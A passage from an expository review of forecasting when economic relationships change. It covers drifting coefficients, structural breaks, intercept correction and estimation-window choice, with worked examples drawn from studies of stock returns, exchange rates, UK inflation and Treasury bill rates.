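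Models with δ = 0.98 held more than 80% of the posterior probability (the probability after taking the data into account) for most of the record. Constant-coefficient models did well over the first 15 years, lost support from 1955 and had almost none from 1974 onwards. Models with δ = 0.96, which let coefficients change fastest, gained support in some later periods, including briefly after the crash of October 1987.

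### The gains over constant coefficients

The table compares the averaged forecasts with the simplest alternative, a forecast that next month's return will equal the historical mean. The error reduction is the improvement in mean squared error, multiplied by 100. The investor's gain is in percentage points a year, after a penalty for risk, for someone who uses the forecasts to adjust their stockholding between zero and 150% of their wealth.

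| Forecasts starting in | 1947 | 1965 | 1976 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error reduction, changing coefficients allowed | 0.0192 | 0.0261 | 0.0304 | 0.0210 |
| Error reduction, constant coefficients only | 0.0046 | 0.0039 | 0.0038 | −0.0012 |
| Investor's gain, changing coefficients allowed | 2.6 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Investor's gain, constant coefficients only | −2.0 | 0.2 | −1.9 | −5.8 |

The advantage over constant coefficients was statistically significant in all four periods on both measures, but the periods overlap, so these are not four independent tests. The error reductions also include a correction for the noise that a larger model adds to its forecasts, which makes them larger than the raw reductions. Byrne and colleagues cite the objection that this correction does not always test whether a forecast has the smaller squared error. The investor's gains do not depend on the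 correction, but they came mostly from recessions. The gain was 25 points a year in the 123 recession months and an insignificant 1.6 points in the other 665.

Dangl and Halling also tested regressions with one predictor at a time, because averaging over thousands of models could have produced some of the improvement. Allowing the coefficient to change improved the forecasts significantly in 28 of 52 comparisons (13 predictors in four periods), and constant coefficients tended to do better in only two. Only one predictor, the valuation difference between market-sensitive and other stocks, beat the historical mean in every period.

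Much of the evidence for drift also depends on that predictor. In a longer data set running from 1927 to 2008, the accumulated evidence strongly favored changing coefficients until 2004, when the predictor dropped out of the data. Support for the two kinds of model then immediately became about equal again. Dangl and Halling report this but leave the explanation to later research. The 80% figure therefore describes this set of predictors, and it is weaker evidence that relationships in the stock market drift in general.

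Earlier researchers had found that the best set of predictors kept changing, which Dangl and Halling treat as another possible sign of drift in the coefficients. When they allowed only constant coefficients, the ten best models together never accounted for more than 16% of the probability, but the ten best eventually accounted for over 80% once the coefficients could change. They suggest that a model with fixed coefficients has to switch predictors to make up for coefficients it cannot adjust.

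### The share-buyback rule of 1982

In November 1982 the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued Rule 10b-18, which made it easier for companies to buy back their own shares. Companies began to return money to shareholders through buybacks as well as dividends. The market's dividend yield fell, and a given yield no longer corresponded to the same total payout to shareholders.

Dangl and Halling tracked the total probability of all the models that used the dividend yield. With changing coefficients, this probability rose immediately after the rule, and it went from 80% at the end of 1975 to 93% at the end of 1987. With constant coefficients, it dropped by 19.9% in March 1983 and fell from 40% to 31% over the same twelve years. The only way to adjust to the change with constant coefficients was to drop the predictor, whereas changing coefficients made it possible to keep the predictor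 and revise its coefficient.

The case is useful because the change was abrupt and its date and cause are known. It suggests that a model of gradual drift can handle some sudden shifts. But the evidence is limited to one rule and one predictor, and Dangl and Halling point out that a predictor's total probability does not directly measure how much it improves the forecasts.

### Exchange rates at three horizons

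Byrne and colleagues applied the same model and four-term split to eight currencies against the US dollar, using monthly data from January 1977 to May 2013. Their predictors were common movements in the exchange rates themselves and variables from standard theories of exchange rates, such as differences in price levels or interest rates between countries. They allowed faster drift, with δ as low as 0.90. They compared their forecasts with a forecast of no change, which economic models of exchange rates have rarely beaten since the early 1980s.

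At a one-month horizon, the averaged forecasts with changing coefficients had typical errors 1.4% to 4.5% larger than the benchmark's for all eight currencies. At three months they did better than the benchmark for seven currencies, and at twelve months they did better for all eight, with errors 6% to 37% smaller. Constant coefficients gave smaller errors than changing ones for seven of the eight currencies at one month, but changing coefficients gave smaller errors for seven of the eight at twelve months.

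Outcome noise was again the largest part of the variance, followed by estimation uncertainty. Uncertainty about the speed of drift was larger than for stocks. For the yen at one month, it was sometimes more than a tenth of the variance left after removing outcome noise, and it peaked around the 2008 financial crisis. At twelve months, it faded after the first few years of forecasts. Byrne and colleagues conclude that their models fail at one month but succeed at longer horizons because the data are enough to determine how fast the coefficients move only at the longer horizons.

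The twelve-month results warrant caution. The outcomes are twelve-month changes measured every month, so neighbouring outcomes share eleven months of exchange-rate movements. The filter assumes that the noise is independent from one month to the next. When the noise is persistent, a run of errors in the same direction looks like a change in the coefficient, so the procedure tends to favour fast drift. The statistical support is also weaker than the average improvement suggests. Only three of the eight twelve-month gains were significant at the 10% level in a test that allowed for the search over many predictors.

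### Separating future drift in UK inflation

Cogley, Morozov and Sargent (2003), in *Bayesian Fan Charts for U.K. Inflation*, used simulation to isolate future drift, which neither of these decompositions does. A fan chart shows a forecast as bands that widen with the horizon, and the Bank of England publishes one for inflation. Cogley and his coauthors built theirs from a vector autoregression, a set of regressions in which each variable depends on recent values of all of them. The variables were inflation, a measure of spare capacity in the economy and a short-term interest rate, from 1957 to the end of 2002. They let both the coefficients and the size of the shocks drift.

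British monetary policy had changed several times over those years, and the estimates changed with it. The level to which inflation tended to return rose from about 3% in the early 1960s to about 13% in the mid-1970s, and had fallen to 2.2% by the end of 2002. Shocks to inflation had once lasted for years, but by 2002 they faded quickly. A model with constant coefficients would have averaged these periods, so its forecasts would have risen towards an average that included the 1970s.

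Cogley and colleagues simulated each possible future by drawing a set of current coefficients from the range consistent with the data, letting those coefficients drift for 20 quarters, and adding random shocks to the economy. They repeated this 5,000 times to produce the full fan chart. They then removed sources of uncertainty one at a time. When they removed future drift, the coefficients stayed at their drawn values for the whole forecast. When they also removed uncertainty about the current coefficients, every simulated future used the same average estimates and differed only in its shocks.

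The three charts were nearly the same up to a year ahead. Five years ahead, the chart that included only shocks put the upper quartile of inflation (the level with a 25% chance of being exceeded) about 0.3 percentage points too low. Restoring uncertainty about the current coefficients closed half of the gap, and restoring future drift closed the rest. The lower quartile hardly changed. Someone who ignored both sources of uncertainty would mainly have underestimated the risk that high inflation would return.

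This decomposition is closer to the four-part split than the other two because it gives future drift its own figure. Uncertainty about the current coefficients still combines estimation error with past drift, as C does. The equal halves are a rough guide to the relative size of the two sources, because they are shares of a gap between quartiles, and such gaps do not add up the way variances do.

### Stock returns over fifty years

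Dangl and Halling forecast one month ahead, where W is tiny. Over decades, future drift can be one of the largest parts of the variance, as Pastor and Stambaugh (2009) found for US stocks in *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?* Many investment advisers recommend stocks to people with long horizons, arguing that good and bad years tend to offset each other, which makes the variance per year lower over thirty years than over one. That argument is based on how much past returns varied. Pastor and Stambaugh instead asked how uncertain an investor should be about future returns after seeing 206 years of data, from 1802 to 2007.

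They began with the case of a fixed but unknown average return. After T years of data, the variance per year of a k-year return is σ²(1 + k/T). This is the formula for a random walk with an estimated trend rate, divided by the horizon. With 206 years of data and a horizon of 50 years, uncertainty about the average adds 24% to the variance per year.

In their full model, the expected return, μ, changes over time. Each year it keeps a fraction β of its distance from a long-run average and receives a new random shock. The investor never observes μ, and the available predictors, such as the dividend yield, indicate it only imperfectly. The variance then has five parts. The table gives their main estimates, as variance per year multiplied by 100.

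| Part | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable yearly returns | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Mean reversion | −4.01 | −5.36 |
| Uncertainty about future expected returns | 2.86 | 5.31 |
| Uncertainty about the current expected return | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Uncertainty about the model's fixed parameters | 1.58 | 1.85 |
| Total | 3.99 | 5.34 |
| Ratio to the one-year variance | 1.36 | 1.82 |

The first part is outcome noise. The third is future drift, which at 50 years is twice as large as the outcome noise. The fourth and fifth correspond roughly to C, split here into the investor's uncertainty about today's expected return and uncertainty about the process that drives it.

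The earlier formulas have no term for mean reversion because they assumed that outcome noise and drift were independent. In the stock market, the two are linked. When expected future returns rise, today's price tends to fall, so a bad year often comes with better prospects for later years. Pastor and Stambaugh estimate the correlation between the two kinds of shock at about −0.9. This produces a negative cross term that more than offsets the future drift, by a wide margin at 25 years but only just at 50. Including drift without the correlation would greatly overstate the long-run risk.

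The total exceeds the one-year variance only because the investor is unsure of the parameters. The most likely values are about 0.9 for β, 0.1 for the share of return variance that comes from changes in expected return, and −0.9 for the correlation. With these values, Pastor and Stambaugh's formula for an investor who knows the parameters and the current expected return gives a 50-year variance per year of about 40% of the one-year figure. Less likely values give much higher variances and raise the average. Over 30 years, the true variance ratio has a 63% probability of being below 1, but its mean is 1.34. An investor can therefore believe that stocks are probably less volatile in the long run and still face more uncertainty about long-run returns.

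The result held under all the prior assumptions that Pastor and Stambaugh tried, with 50-year ratios from 1.45 to 1.96. It depended more on the assumption that predictors are imperfect. In quarterly data from 1952, the 50-year ratio was 1.3 to 1.4 with imperfect predictors and 0.6 with predictors that reveal the expected return exactly.

Jondeau, Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *When Are Stocks Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, reversed the conclusion by adding one restriction, that investors never expect stocks to return less than a safe asset. The restriction rules out many possible paths for the expected return and helps to estimate the parameters more precisely. Long-run variance then fell below short-run variance, even after allowing for estimation risk. Few people would find the restriction unreasonable, so the dispute shows that a long-range forecast can depend heavily on how much the forecaster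 thinks a relationship could change.

### Whether coefficients can wander without limit

A coefficient that follows a random walk has no level to return to, so given enough time it can reach any value, including values that make no economic sense. The variance of its future position grows in proportion to the forecast horizon, without limit. Dangl and Halling accept that the assumption is theoretically unattractive, because it implies that expected stock returns could drift to any height. They reply that each month's data pull the estimates back towards what the market is doing, and that the alternative produces worse forecasts.

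Dangl and Halling also replaced the random walk with θ(t) = Gθ(t−1) + w(t), trying values of G from 0.96 to 0.99. When G is below 1, each coefficient loses a fixed fraction of its value every month before the random step. The gains disappeared. For forecasts from 1947 on, the error reduction relative to the historical mean fell from 0.018 with a random walk to 0.003 with G = 0.99, which was not statistically significant. The investor's gain of 4.6 points a year became a loss of 0.8 points. They think the random walk does better because it leaves fewer quantities to estimate.

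The test is narrow because Dangl and Halling's equation pulls every coefficient towards zero at the same speed. A coefficient of zero means that the predictor is useless, so the test rejects only the idea that all the relationships fade away over time, not the more plausible idea that each coefficient returns to its own average. Dangl and Halling concede that forcing the same behaviour on all the coefficients may have favoured the random walk, and say they had too little data to estimate a more general version.

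The test also used one-month forecasts, while the objection applies mainly to long ones. With the same drift variance q, a random walk and a process with G = 0.99 both add q to the variance in the first month. After a year, the random walk has added 12q and the G = 0.99 process 10.8q. After ten years, the figures are 120q and 46q, and the G = 0.99 process can never add more than about 50q. The two could therefore be very hard to distinguish using monthly results and still give very different error bars for the next decade.

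Both longer-range studies therefore limit the movement. Pastor and Stambaugh's expected return always reverts towards a long-run average. Cogley and colleagues keep the random walk but discard any path of the coefficients that would make inflation, output or interest rates explode. They note that this also shifts their estimates towards slower drift, since fast drift is more likely to produce explosive paths. They describe the limit as a prior belief about these variables, and say that whether it suits other variables or economies is a matter of judgement.

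## The case for sudden shifts

Some relationships seem to hold for years and then change within months, rather than through the many small steps that models of gradual drift assume. The change may follow a new law, a war, a financial crisis or a change of policy. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, argue that the location shift, a sudden and lasting change in the long-run average of the thing forecast, is "the key culprit" when forecasts turn out much worse than a model's record suggested. On their account, estimation error and changes in slopes mostly make forecasts more scattered, whereas a location shift produces a run of errors in the same direction.

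British consumer spending in the late 1980s is an example. In an interview with Ericsson (2016), published as *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice*, Hendry traced the Treasury's poor forecasts to the Building Societies Act of 1986, which made credit easier to get. Households borrowed heavily and spent more than their income for about three years. The Treasury's models pulled forecasts of spending back towards its old long-run relationship with income. When spending rose above that level, the models predicted a decline, so the forecasts moved in the opposite direction to the outcomes. Hendry had helped to develop this type of model, and he said the failure was partly his fault.

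### Five parts of a forecast error

A first-order autoregression is the simplest model with this kind of feedback:

y(t) = φ + ρ[y(t−1) − φ] + ε(t), where ε has variance σ²

Here φ is the long-run mean and ρ is the persistence, the share of any gap between y and its mean that remains one period later. A forecaster with estimates φ̂ and ρ̂ and a latest observation y predicts φ̂ + ρ̂(y − φ̂) for the next period. Suppose that just after the forecast, the mean changes to φ* and the persistence to ρ*. The outcome is then φ* + ρ*(y − φ*) + ε. Subtracting the forecast and collecting terms gives

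error = (1−ρ*)(φ*−φ) + (ρ*−ρ)(y−φ) + (1−ρ̂)(φ−φ̂) + (ρ−ρ̂)(y−φ) + ε

The first two terms come from the changes in the mean and the persistence. The next two have the same form, with estimation errors in place of the changes, and the last is outcome noise.

In this example, the mean is 5, the persistence is 0.8, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.5, and the forecaster has 100 observations. The table shows each change separately.

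| Part of the error | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rises from 5 to 8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Error in the estimated mean | about 0 | 0.05 |
| Error in the estimated persistence | about 0 | 0.05 |
| Outcome noise | 0 | 0.5 |

The persistence term averages zero because its sign depends on whether the series was above or below its mean when the change came. If y was 1 above its mean, it now falls back faster than the forecaster expected, and the error is −0.3. If y was 1 below, the error is +0.3. Before the change, the series was above its mean about as often as below it, so these errors cancel on average. The mean-shift term does not contain y, so it has the same sign wherever the series started. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* shows more generally that forecasts remain unbiased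 on average when the autoregressive coefficients or the noise variance break, as long as the long-run mean does not change.

A forecaster who keeps the old parameters will also be 0.6 too low on average in every later period. Forecasts made before the shift do worse for later dates. Their average error h periods ahead is 3(1 − 0.8^h), which is 2.0 at five periods and 2.7 at ten, more than three times the spread that noise alone would produce.

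The change in persistence raises the typical one-period-ahead forecast error from 0.50 to 0.56. Clements and Hendry also warn that an undetected change of this kind could seriously mislead anyone using the model to choose a policy, since the policy's estimated effect depends on the slopes. But the change is hard to see in a record of forecast errors, and it does not make them systematically too high or too low.

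### Slope changes that move the mean

Whether a slope change is this mild depends on what stays constant. Economists often write the same autoregression with an intercept, as y(t) = γ + ρy(t−1) + ε(t), so the long-run mean is γ/(1−ρ). If the intercept stays at 1, raising the persistence ρ from 0.8 to 0.875 raises the mean from 5 to 8. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, call this an induced shift, and call a shift caused by a change in the intercept a direct shift.

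Regressions on other variables behave the same way. A change of 0.3 in a predictor's coefficient moves the average outcome by 3 if the predictor averages 10, but not at all if it averages zero. Hendry told Ericsson that this resolved a puzzle he had met on a Treasury advisory panel. Economists there would present several models of investment that were hard to distinguish using past data, then admit that the next observation had rejected all of them. A location shift could explain that, because it would affect every model at once.

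The claim that location shifts cause most forecast failure is therefore partly a claim about how to classify change. A break in a slope counts as a location shift whenever it moves the long-run mean, and most economic variables do not average zero. We can work out algebraically which changes push errors to one side, but we need historical data to learn how common those changes are. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, found many abrupt shifts in the growth rate of Britain's post-war economy, most of which coincided with major changes in economic policy that few people had expected.

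### Shifts well before the forecast date

A shift can still spoil forecasts made long afterwards, because a persistent series takes time to reach its new mean. In the induced shift from 5 to 8, the series closes an eighth of the remaining gap each period, so after five periods it averages about 6.5. If a forecaster at that point knows the new mean is 8 but still uses the old persistence of 0.8, the forecast climbs towards 8 too quickly and is too high by about 0.3 on average five periods ahead. The slope error no longer cancels, because the series is now below its new mean on average. Castle and colleagues added a term for this to the earlier list of forecast errors, which had covered only shifts at the forecast date.

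Their work began with a puzzle about the pandemic. They fitted a first-order autoregression to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020, which included the largest fall on record, and forecast each month from January 2021 to June 2022. The model described 2019 and 2020 very badly but forecast well. They then used a method that tries a separate adjustment at every date and keeps the statistically significant ones, which were three one-month adjustments and four lasting steps. The typical error within the sample fell to 0.2%, but the forecasts became very poor.

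The plain model's success was partly an accident. When a model leaves out a shift, the estimated persistence moves towards 1, because a series that stays away from its old mean looks like one that never returns. With ρ̂ = 1, the forecast is simply the latest value, and the old mean drops out. The other model used steps to represent the fall and recovery as changes in level, and it held the persistence constant. Castle and colleagues propose keeping the steps and adding the product of each step and the previous value of the series, so that the persistence can change on the same date as the level. This can improve forecasts markedly after an induced shift, but it depends on finding the right dates.

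### Intercept correction and differencing

A forecaster who doesn't know the date or cause of a shift can still react to its effects by using intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. If the last forecast was 0.6 too low, the correction raises the next one by 0.6.

Differencing leads to the same place by another route. Subtracting last period's version of the autoregression from this period's removes φ, and the forecast becomes

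forecast = y(T) + ρ[y(T) − y(T−1)]

The forecast is the latest value plus a fraction of the latest change. The old mean no longer appears in the formula, so the forecast cannot return to it. For one period ahead, this forecast equals the intercept-corrected one.

The correction also adds noise to the forecast, because the latest error includes that period's outcome noise, which doesn't help predict the next period. The corrected forecast's error is ε(T+1) − ε(T), with variance 2σ² instead of σ². Averaging the last r errors reduces the variance to σ²(1 + 1/r), but the correction then takes r periods to reach full size. Martinez, Castle and Hendry developed a smoothed method of this general kind in 2022, and Castle and colleagues show that its error formula is a special case of their own.

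The table gives the mean squared error of one-period forecasts in the example. It assumes that the forecaster knew the old parameters exactly and that the mean then rose from 5 to 8 while the persistence stayed the same.

| Forecast | No shift | First period of the new mean | Fifth period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Add the latest error | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Add the average of the last four errors | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

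No correction helps in the first period, because all the errors it uses predate the shift. From the second period, the full correction has no bias. It beats the original model only if the bias exceeds the standard deviation of the noise, which here means a shift of more than 2.5. When there is no shift, it doubles the squared error. Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, also finds that such corrections usually lower bias but raise variance.

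For a shift of this size, the four-period average looks better than the full correction because it adds much less error in quiet times and is nearly as accurate by the second period. For a shift of 10, the full correction is much more accurate in that period, with a squared error of 0.50 compared with 2.56 for the average. The best amount of smoothing therefore depends on how large and how frequent the shifts are. The Kalman filter in the earlier worked example moved its estimate by 9.5% of each surprise. That setting suits small, steady changes, but would take about seven periods to close half the gap left by a sudden shift.

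Intercept correction can also change a forecast when no shift has occurred. If the latest figure was mismeasured, the correction carries the mistake into the next forecast. If the figure reflected an isolated extreme event, the correction moves the forecast even though the mean hasn't changed. Hendry's 2017 paper points out that several extreme outcomes in a row on the same side of the mean are very unlikely to be independent draws from an unchanged distribution, even one prone to extremes. During the financial crisis, investment managers complained of successive events many standard deviations from the past mean. If the mean had moved, those events would have been ordinary draws from the new distribution. A run of errors is therefore better grounds for correction than a single large one, but waiting for a run loses some of the speed that made the correction attractive.

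### Adding future breaks to the variance

Forecasters can correct for a shift only after it happens, so corrections don't help them set error bars that cover future shifts. For that, they need a probability that a shift will occur and a distribution for its size.

Take a series that varies around a mean, and suppose that in each period there is a chance p of a break. After a break, the mean is a new draw from a distribution with variance B. The probability of at least one break within h periods is 1 − (1−p)^h. If the current mean is at the centre of the distribution, the variance from future drift is

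B[1 − (1−p)^h]

Over short horizons this is close to pBh, the amount a random walk with drift variance q = pB would add. The first worked example used q = 1. A 1% chance per period of a break with a standard deviation of 10 also gives pB = 1, and the two kinds of change compare as follows.

| Periods ahead | Random walk | Rare breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 11.4 |
| 120 | 120 | 70 |
| No limit | unlimited | 100 |

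At 12 periods, rare breaks and the random walk produce nearly the same variance. With rare breaks, however, there is an 89% chance that the mean will not have moved. There is also a 3.4% chance that it will have moved by more than 10.4, compared with 0.3% for the random walk. A forecaster who reports only the variance would miss this difference. Over long horizons, the variance from breaks levels off because each new mean replaces the last one instead of adding to it.

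If the current mean is far from the centre, the possibility of a break also changes the central forecast, which moves towards the average of past regimes as the horizon lengthens. (A regime is the period between two breaks.)

### Treasury bill rates after 1997

*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, working paper 2004, final version 2006) built this idea into a full forecasting model. It treated the coefficients and noise variance of each regime as draws from a common distribution, which it estimated from the regimes in the data. The next regime will probably resemble past ones if those were alike, but if they differed widely, the forecast after a break has to be much less certain. The model estimates the chance of another break partly from the lengths of past regimes.

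To forecast, they considered each possible pattern of future breaks. If a pattern had no break, they used the coefficients of the latest regime. If it had one or more, they drew new coefficients and a new noise variance from the common distribution. They then averaged the forecasts, weighting each by the probability of its pattern.

They applied the method to the monthly interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills (short-term government debt) from July 1947. The data up to December 1997 favoured six breaks. When they let the number of breaks vary, six had a probability of 82% and seven had 18%. The last regime began in July 1989 and had been unusually calm. Under their uninformative starting assumptions, its length implies about a 1.5% chance of a break each month and a roughly even chance of at least one within five years.

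Pesaran and colleagues forecast every month from January 1998 to December 2002. The typical errors were:

| Method | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Model with possible future breaks | 1.36 |
| Constant coefficients, all data | 2.06 |
| Constant coefficients, last five years | 2.00 |
| Older data discounted, δ = 0.95 | 2.04 |

The three alternatives weight the past differently, but this made almost no difference here. Allowing for future breaks reduced the typical error by about a third. It also improved the error bars. In 2001 and 2002, when rates fell sharply, the outcome lay in the outer tenth of the no-break distribution about two thirds of the time, but never in the outer tenth of the distribution that allowed for breaks.

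All 60 forecasts started from the same month, however, so they test the method at many horizons but from only one starting point, shortly before a large fall in rates. A separate analysis of the later data suggested that a break had probably occurred, which is the situation the method is designed for. Forecasts starting in 1990 would have covered a calm regime, where the wider error bars could have made them less precise with no benefit. The result shows that the method can work when a break occurs, but not how often the gain would outweigh the loss of precision.

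### Break risk and estimation risk for investors

In the example with rare breaks, the average of 100 observations from a single regime has an estimation variance of 1 at every horizon, while possible breaks add 11.4 after 12 periods and 70 after 120. Break risk therefore grows relative to estimation error as the horizon lengthens.

Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2011), in *Predictability of stock returns and asset allocation under structural breaks*, studied this problem for buy-and-hold stock investors. They found several breaks in models that predict returns from the dividend yield or a short-term interest rate. After allowing for past and future breaks, they concluded that unstable models are a very important source of long-run risk. The risk can be large enough that investors should put a smaller share of their wealth in stocks the longer they plan to hold them. Pastor and Stambaugh also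 found higher long-run risk, but they used an expected return that changes every year, so the concern about long horizons does not depend on whether change is sudden or gradual.

### A few breaks to learn from

Six breaks in fifty years is more than most records contain, but it is still very little evidence about the seventh. Even if the means of all seven regimes were known exactly and came from a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of that distribution would run from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate. The variance B could then be from 0.4 to almost 5 times its estimated value, and this range doesn't include uncertainty about how often breaks happen. Starting assumptions matter more when data are this scarce. Pesaran and colleagues report that most of theirs made little difference, but low values of one setting forced the coefficients of all the regimes close together.

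Forecasters also struggle to use a break that has just happened. In *Reconciling the Return Predictability Evidence*, Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh (2008) examined ratios such as dividends to prices, which seem to predict stock returns in past data but forecast them poorly. They argue that the normal level of these ratios has shifted. Suppose each point of dividend yield above the normal level predicts returns half a point above average. If the normal level falls from 4% to 2%, a forecaster who still uses 4% will predict returns one point below average when the yield is exactly normal. The coefficient will seem unstable even though it never changed. When Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh adjusted the ratios for such shifts, the relationship with returns was significant and stable. Shifts in the normal level could instead explain some of the unstable coefficients that Dangl and Halling modelled as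 gradual drift.

The adjustment worked well in hindsight but was hard to exploit in real time. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh attribute the difficulty to uncertainty about the size of the shifts rather than their dates. The autoregression with persistence 0.8 shows why the size can be harder to estimate. Even if the forecaster knows the date and the persistence, the standard error of the new mean after n periods is 2.5/√n. After four periods, a rise of 3 is 2.4 standard errors from zero, so the forecaster can be fairly confident that the mean has risen, but a 95% interval for the size of the rise runs from about 0.5 to 5.5. With a persistence of 0.95, the standard error would be four times as large.

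A model of breaks can allow for this kind of ignorance. The estimate for a new regime starts near the average of earlier regimes and moves away as observations accumulate, so a few misleading months do less damage. Pesaran and colleagues think this pull towards the average explains much of their method's success. Uncertainty about the regimes' common distribution also widens the forecast. Leaving out future breaks amounts to estimating their variance as zero, which is a poor estimate for a series that has already broken six times.

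The evidence for any particular way of modelling the breaks is weaker. *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* tested several models that differ in how they treat the timing of breaks and the behaviour of each new regime. Breaks were present and mattered for forecasting in the vast majority of the series, but no single model was clearly best.

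## Choosing how much past to use without modelling the change

When no model of change is clearly best, a forecaster can try to do without one. To estimate today's mean, it may be enough to know the age at which including older data starts to add more error from drift than it removes from sampling noise. Finding that age takes some information, but less than modelling the change.

### The best window for a drifting mean

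When the mean follows a random walk, two parts of the forecast error depend on the window: estimation error, σ²/m, and past drift, which is close to qm/3 − q/2. Adding one more observation lowers the first by about σ²/m² and raises the second by q/3. The total is smallest when these changes are equal, which gives

m ≈ √3·σ/√q

In the worked example, with σ = 10 and q = 1, the best window is 17 observations.

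| Window | Estimation error | Past drift | Typical error in today's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 11.1 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 17 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| 34 | 2.9 | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 32.8 | 5.8 |

At the best window, changing relationships and sampling noise contribute nearly equally to the error. The typical error is 3.3, slightly above the 3.1 of the Kalman filter, which gives each observation its ideal weight. The same formula produced the 26-year window for solar trend rates.

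A rough idea of the drift is enough to choose a window. The table shows that halving or doubling the best window raises the typical error by only about a tenth. Because m depends on the square root of q, a forecaster whose guess at q is wrong by a factor of four will choose a window that is wrong by a factor of two.

The kind of change matters as well as its speed. If the mean moves by a constant amount b each period, an average of m observations lags (m−1)/2 periods behind, and its squared bias is b²(m−1)²/4. The best window then satisfies

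m²(m−1) = 2σ²/b²

For the winter temperature trend that Livezey and colleagues considered, 0.05σ a year, this gives a best averaging window of about 10 years. The mean squared error at the end of the record is then 0.15σ², compared with 0.56σ² for the usual thirty-year normal. For a forecast ten years ahead, the best window shortens to about six years, but under a random walk it is the same at every horizon. A forecaster who is sure of a steady trend would do better to fit the trend than to shorten the average.

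### Data from before a known break

Suppose instead that the mean changed once, by an amount Δ, with n1 observations before the break and n2 after it. An average of the new data alone has no bias and a variance of σ²/n2. An average of all the data has a smaller variance, σ²/(n1+n2), but a fraction n1/(n1+n2) of it describes the old mean. Its mean squared error is

[n1/(n1+n2)]²Δ² + σ²/(n1+n2)

This is below σ²/n2 only if

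Δ² < σ²(1/n1 + 1/n2)

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the old and new averages, so including all the old data helps only if the true break is smaller than one standard error of its estimate.

With 80 old observations, 20 new ones and σ = 10, dropping the old data reduces the mean squared error if the break is larger than 2.5. A conventional significance test is a poor guide to which data to keep, because the estimated break must be about two standard errors, or 5, to be significant. If the true break is 4, the result will be insignificant nearly two times in three, even though including all the old data would raise the mean squared error from 5 to 11.2.

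A forecaster can also keep the observations from before a break but give them less weight. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derives the weights that minimise the squared forecast error. For a single break in a mean, every observation on the same side of the break gets the same weight, and a new observation gets 1 + n1Δ²/σ² times the weight of an old one, where n1 is the number of old observations, Δ is the size of the break and σ² is the variance of the noise. Treating the squared break as extra variance in the old average gives the same weights. In the example with a break of 2.5, the old average has a mean squared error of 7.5 (a variance of 1.25 plus a squared bias of 6.25), and the new average has one of 5. Weighting each average by the inverse of its mean squared error gives the old one 40% of the weight and the new one 60%.

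The table shows the mean squared error in estimating today's mean for three sizes of break. The best window is an equally weighted average of recent data that includes as many old observations as needed to minimise this error.

| Method | Break of 1 | Break of 2.5 | Break of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 observations | 1.6 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| The 20 new observations | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Best window | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
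| Optimal weights | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

At the threshold, using all the old data and using none of it both give an error of 5. A window with 13 of the 80 old observations reduces the error to 4, and optimal weights reduce it to 3. The best window includes all the old data only when Δ² is below half the threshold, which here means a break smaller than about 1.8.

Pesaran and colleagues show that, with more than one break, the best weights can be larger for the oldest observations than for the newest. This can happen when the oldest mean was below today's and a later one was above it, because the biases from the two periods partly cancel.

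### When the date and size of the break are unknown

These gains assume that the forecaster knows when the break happened and how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, examined the case where both must be estimated. They first proved, for regressions whose predictors are unrelated to the noise, that old data are more useful when the break is small, when few new observations are available, and when the noise was smaller before the break than after it. Old data can therefore be worth keeping even after a sizeable break, if they are much less noisy than the new data.

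They then simulated an outcome that depends on its own previous value and a predictor. In one set of simulations, the predictor's coefficient rose from 1 to 1.5 (a small break) or 2 (a large one) after observation 75 of 100. The table gives the mean squared forecast error relative to that of a forecast that used all the data.

| Method | No break | Small break | Large break |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only, true date known | – | 0.75 | 0.37 |
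| New data only, date estimated | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Window balancing bias and variance, date and size estimated | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Average of forecasts from many windows, no date estimated | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The window that balanced bias against variance was meant to improve on discarding the old data, but it did slightly worse because it relied on poor estimates of the break. Even for the large break, the estimated date averaged 62, when the true date was 75. Averaging the forecasts from many windows avoided this problem because it needs no estimate of the break's date or size. Among the feasible methods in the table, it was the best for the small break and the worst for the large one, which was easy to detect. When there was no break, it raised the squared error by only 3%.

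Pesaran and colleagues also averaged their optimal weights over every possible break date, treating all dates as equally likely. In a long sample, the size of the break has little effect on these averaged weights, and the weight on observation t out of T is roughly proportional to −log(1 − t/T). With 100 observations, the latest gets 4.5% of the weight, the fiftieth 0.7% and the first 0.01%.

In the example with 80 old and 20 new observations, these robust weights give mean squared errors of 2.2, 3.4 and 7.7 for breaks of 1, 2.5 and 5. At the threshold they beat the best window, which can only be chosen by knowing the break exactly. When the mean has not changed, they roughly double the estimation error, from 1 to 1.9. They also do fairly well when the mean drifts continuously. With 100 observations and q = 1, the typical error in today's mean is about 3.8, compared with 5.8 for equal weights.

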